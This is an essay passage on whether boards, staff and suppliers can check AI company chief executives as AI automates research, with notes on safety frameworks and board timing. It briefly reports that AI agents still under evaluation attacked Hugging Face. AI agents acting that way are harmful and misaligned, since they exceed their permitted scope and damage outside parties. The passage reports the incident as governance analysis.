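Google DeepMind's framework defines a threshold at which AI could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. No company has publicly claimed to have reached it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" included working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

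*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), an outside test, reported less impressive results. AI agents were given research questions from two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they fit the view that AI is taking over the execution of research faster than the judgment about what is worth doing. Anthropic still had about 5,300 employees at the end of September.

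The direction of automation at AI companies is clearer than its pace. According to Mowshowitz, the central plan in Anthropic's prospectus is to "close the loop," meaning to have AI develop better AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed in this. Commercial pressure could therefore make a chief executive independent of the staff, even if the executive never wanted to escape a check.

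One objection is that the researchers who remain after AI takes over most of the work would be the hardest to replace, so they would gain power even as the staff as a whole lost it. If AI did 95 percent of the research but the rest still required human judgment, the few people who supplied that judgment could stop the research by leaving. However, a chief executive would find it easier to keep twenty people loyal than two thousand, and could choose them partly for loyalty.

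Staff may also be a poor check even before automation, because they can side with the chief executive against the board, as they did in 2023. This complicates Davidson and colleagues' argument as it applies to boards, because automation could make a chief executive easier to dismiss. If most of the research would continue whoever resigned, directors could refuse to give in to staff who threatened to leave.

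Automation's effect on the board's power would depend on who controls the AI systems. A board that dismissed its chief executive would need someone to cut off that person's access to the models and computers, and someone whose instructions the models would follow afterwards. Automation weakens the board if access runs through a few people the chief executive appointed, but it might strengthen the board if changes to access need approval from the board or an independent security team. I know of no company that has published such a rule, so the net effect is still a forecast.

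AI companies would still depend on their suppliers even if AI replaced their employees. Anthropic has committed about $450 billion to cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, much of it with Google and Amazon, according to the Wall Street Journal. A company that runs on AI instead of people needs even more computing power, so its suppliers could gain some of the leverage its employees lose. Microsoft's support for Sam Altman after OpenAI's board fired him in 2023 suggests that suppliers might use that leverage to protect a chief executive.

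### Decisions that can't wait for the next meeting

If a board meets every two months, a problem that arises on a random day comes an average of one month before the next meeting. In July 2026, only a week passed between the server crash at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face. A month later, OpenAI decided overnight that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It began releasing the model less than four weeks later.

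Kolter's committee can hold a call between meetings, and may well have done so, but someone has to tell it that a decision is coming. The fast track for sudden risks in the *Preparedness Framework* has the chair of the Safety Advisory Group coordinate with management, and doesn't mention the committee.

The usefulness of a board's formal power also depends on timing. If management needs the board's approval before it acts, a slow board delays the decision, but if the board can only reverse the decision afterwards, the decision stands until the board acts. A late reversal is tolerable for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can switch it off. It is useless if the company has published the model for anyone to copy, if thieves have taken it, or if the harm is already done.

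A veto over releases may also come too late, because models can do harm before they are released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still under evaluation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires some safeguards only before a model goes to outsiders or into risky internal use, and exempts further development. OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and that it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Its committee's remit covers development as well as release, but OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets "safety and security," so outsiders can't tell which training decisions need the committee's approval.

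OpenAI's directors moved quickly in 2023 and made avoidable mistakes, so speed doesn't guarantee that a board will act well. Directors could instead decide in advance, while they have time to think, what test result would stop a training run. The chief executive would then have to argue for an exception, and directors wouldn't have to work up the courage to object.

OpenAI tried something like this but didn't keep to it. It wrote in its framework that it expected to set out further rules before any model reached the critical level, but it designated Astra as critical without having done so. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them.

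On December 1, Altman and Brockman proposed that all developers agree on thresholds and prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI has published scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them, InfoCom reports. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A board that adopted such a threshold could act as soon as a model crossed it, but it would need someone other than management to report the crossing.
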